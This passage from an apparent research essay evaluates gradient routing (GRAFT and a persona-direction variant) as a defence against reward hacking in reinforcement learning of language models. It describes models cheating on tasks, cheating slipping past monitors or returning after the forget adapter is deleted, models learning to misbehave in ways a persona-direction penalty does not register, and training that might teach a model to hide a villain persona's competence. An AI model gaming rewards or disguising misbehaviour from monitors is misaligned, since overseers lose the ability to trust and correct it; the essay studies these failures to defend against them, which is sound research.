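GRAFT also can't teach a task that the model never attempts. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every prompt, including those where cheating earned nothing, so training had no honest successes to reinforce. Penalties worked slightly better in that version because they made the model try something else. Leaving out the anchor updates made no significant difference in the number puzzle but brought task performance close to zero in two of the toy tasks. A company may struggle to find an anchor environment without loopholes. Ward and colleagues had some success using the original task with a penalty instead, though this exposes the retain adapter to the monitor.

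None of the RL experiments used a language model as a monitor, although companies probably would, and each RL task consisted of a single answer. The model also cheats with full skill throughout training. If the training environment is connected to real systems, an attack on them would do damage before anyone deletes the adapter.

### When training resumes after the deletion

TAR, SEAM and similar defences prepare the weights once, and whoever trains the model next may or may not preserve the defence. The developer instead applies GRAFT at every step of RL, so a developer who controls the training doesn't need to predict the run's length or learning rate.

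That protection ends if ordinary RL begins after the deletion. In the two-block example, deleting the side block when $c$ is 1/3 leaves an error of 2/3. If training continues on the same harmful examples, only the main block can learn from them, and $c$ rises to 1. Ward and colleagues report no experiment that continued training after deleting the forget adapter, so we don't know how quickly this would happen in a real model.

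Their own figures give some reason to expect that cheating could return quickly. After the deletion, the model still cheated 1.6% of the time. If each answer had that chance independently, 23% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one cheat, and cheating gets more reward than honesty on any puzzle the model can't solve. In the same environment, a model that cheated 4.7% of the time had come to cheat in most of its answers within 200 steps. Even a starting rate of zero might not prevent this, since *RL creates split personas* argues that rewards for slight misbehaviour can build up to serious cheating.

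The deletion could also make undetected cheats more common. If the model never discovered them because an easier cheat already earned the full reward, further training could lead it to find them once the easier cheat is gone. A penalty on flagged answers in the next round would make this more likely, because undetected cheats would be the only ones that still earned reward.

A developer who plans several rounds of RL could therefore give customers a copy of the model without the forget adapter and keep a copy with it for further training, with routing switched on. Starting each round with a new, empty forget adapter would be riskier, because undetected cheats would update the retain adapter before the forget adapter had learned enough to absorb them. In some of the toy tasks, cheating in the model without its forget adapter began to fall only after the total reward had levelled off, so a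 developer who stopped training and deleted the adapter when the reward levelled off would have done so too early.

Routing would also have to continue through any supervised fine-tuning between rounds of RL. If the next round has no loopholes, ordinary RL wouldn't reward cheating and might leave the deletion intact. But the developer used GRAFT because it couldn't be sure of finding every loophole.

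An attacker who has the published weights can train them without routing, so the protection depends on how little of the harmful ability remains in those weights. GRAFT freezes the original model, so deleting the forget adapter removes only abilities learned during RL and leaves those the model already had. Routing during pretraining can leave less of the ability behind. Shilov and colleagues' routed model took as many steps to relearn biology as one that had never been trained on biology articles. That test used supervised fine-tuning on biology text, which an attacker could also do.

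### Routing a persona

GRAFT needs a monitor that flags bad answers, and a misaligned persona may be harder to recognise than a test that always passes. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, a forum thread attached to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, contains a proposal that does without flagged answers. The developer would first find the directions in the model's internal activity that are related to changes of persona, such as the misaligned-persona feature in Wang and colleagues' work. During RL, it would split each change into two parts:

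$$g_{\text{adapter}} = UU^{\top} g, \qquad g_{\text{main}} = (I - UU^{\top})\,g$$

Here $g$ is the change and the columns of $U$ are the persona directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. For example, if there is one persona direction and a change moves the model 3 units along it and 4 at right angles to it, the adapter learns the 3 and the main weights learn the 4. The developer could then watch the adapter grow, find which training environments caused the growth, and either repair them and restart from an earlier copy or discard the adapter at the end.

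The thread's argument for this is that RL tends to produce models that get around any constraint that stops them from earning reward. If a developer penalises activity along a persona direction, the model may learn to misbehave in a way that doesn't register along that direction. Routing lets the model learn the behaviour, which reduces the pressure to disguise it, if the adapter is large enough to hold what the model learns.

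But this method depends on choosing the right directions. Drake and Eberstadt's models could become broadly harmful without moving along the direction associated with the misaligned persona. Under this proposal, such a change would go into the main weights. The proposer suggested routing emergent misalignment during RL as an obvious first experiment, and another participant planned to try something similar with harmful traits.

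A different experiment from 2026 tested whether a steering vector for cheating could replace the monitor. To build the vector, an independent researcher took about 20 programming problems, each with an honest and a cheating solution, and averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between the two solutions. During RL on Qwen3-4B, the researcher used the vector to decide which updates to send to an adapter that would later be deleted.

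With routing, the final model never cheated in the test, compared with 32% of the time without it. But a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well. The researcher had added ready-made cheating answers to the early batches to save time, while the model wrote all the honest answers, so almost any meaningful direction could separate the two sources, even one unrelated to cheating.

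When the model wrote all the answers itself, the vectors failed to distinguish cheating from honest work reliably. The researcher scored them on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts false alarms more heavily than misses. False alarms are a problem here because they send honest solutions to the adapter that the developer will delete. The best vector made without labelled answers scored 0.45, and the vampire vector scored 0.37. Even a direction fitted to the correct labels scored only 0.69, so the vectors failed partly because no single direction separated the two kinds of answer. Full training runs confirmed that the vectors were too imprecise to use for routing.

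The researcher then used the vector only to set the starting weights of two adapters, pointing one towards cheating and the other away from it, and relied on absorption to concentrate cheating in the first. Deleting the first adapter reduced cheating from 53% to 20%. In a control with the directions swapped, the final model cheated 22% of the time and solved slightly fewer problems. The test had only 32 problems, so it is hard to say that the vector's direction helped at all.

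A monitor that reads the answers may therefore suit a persona better than a single direction. If a developer has already made the villain incompetent and has a monitor that recognises most of its answers, routing those answers to a forget adapter would keep the villain's occasional successes from improving the retained weights much. This would matter most when the reward has a loophole that the villain can exploit, or when prompts call for a villain.

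Gradient routing wouldn't stop skills from spreading from the Assistant to the villain, because the Assistant's honest answers have to update the retain adapter, which the villain also uses. In the earlier two-persona calculation, even a modest spillover from the Assistant helped the villain far more than its own rewards did, so routing the villain's answers would change little.

The anchor step might help with this part of the problem. Instead of using a separate task, the developer could use prompts that bring out the villain, switch the forget adapter off, and train the retain adapter to keep giving the villain's usual bad answers. The developer would also use similar prompts for the Assistant and train the adapter to keep giving good answers. This would renew the coupling throughout RL instead of relying on it to last, but nobody has reported trying it. The training could teach the model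 to hide the villain's competence without removing it, and the developer would have to stop the incompetence from spreading to the Assistant.
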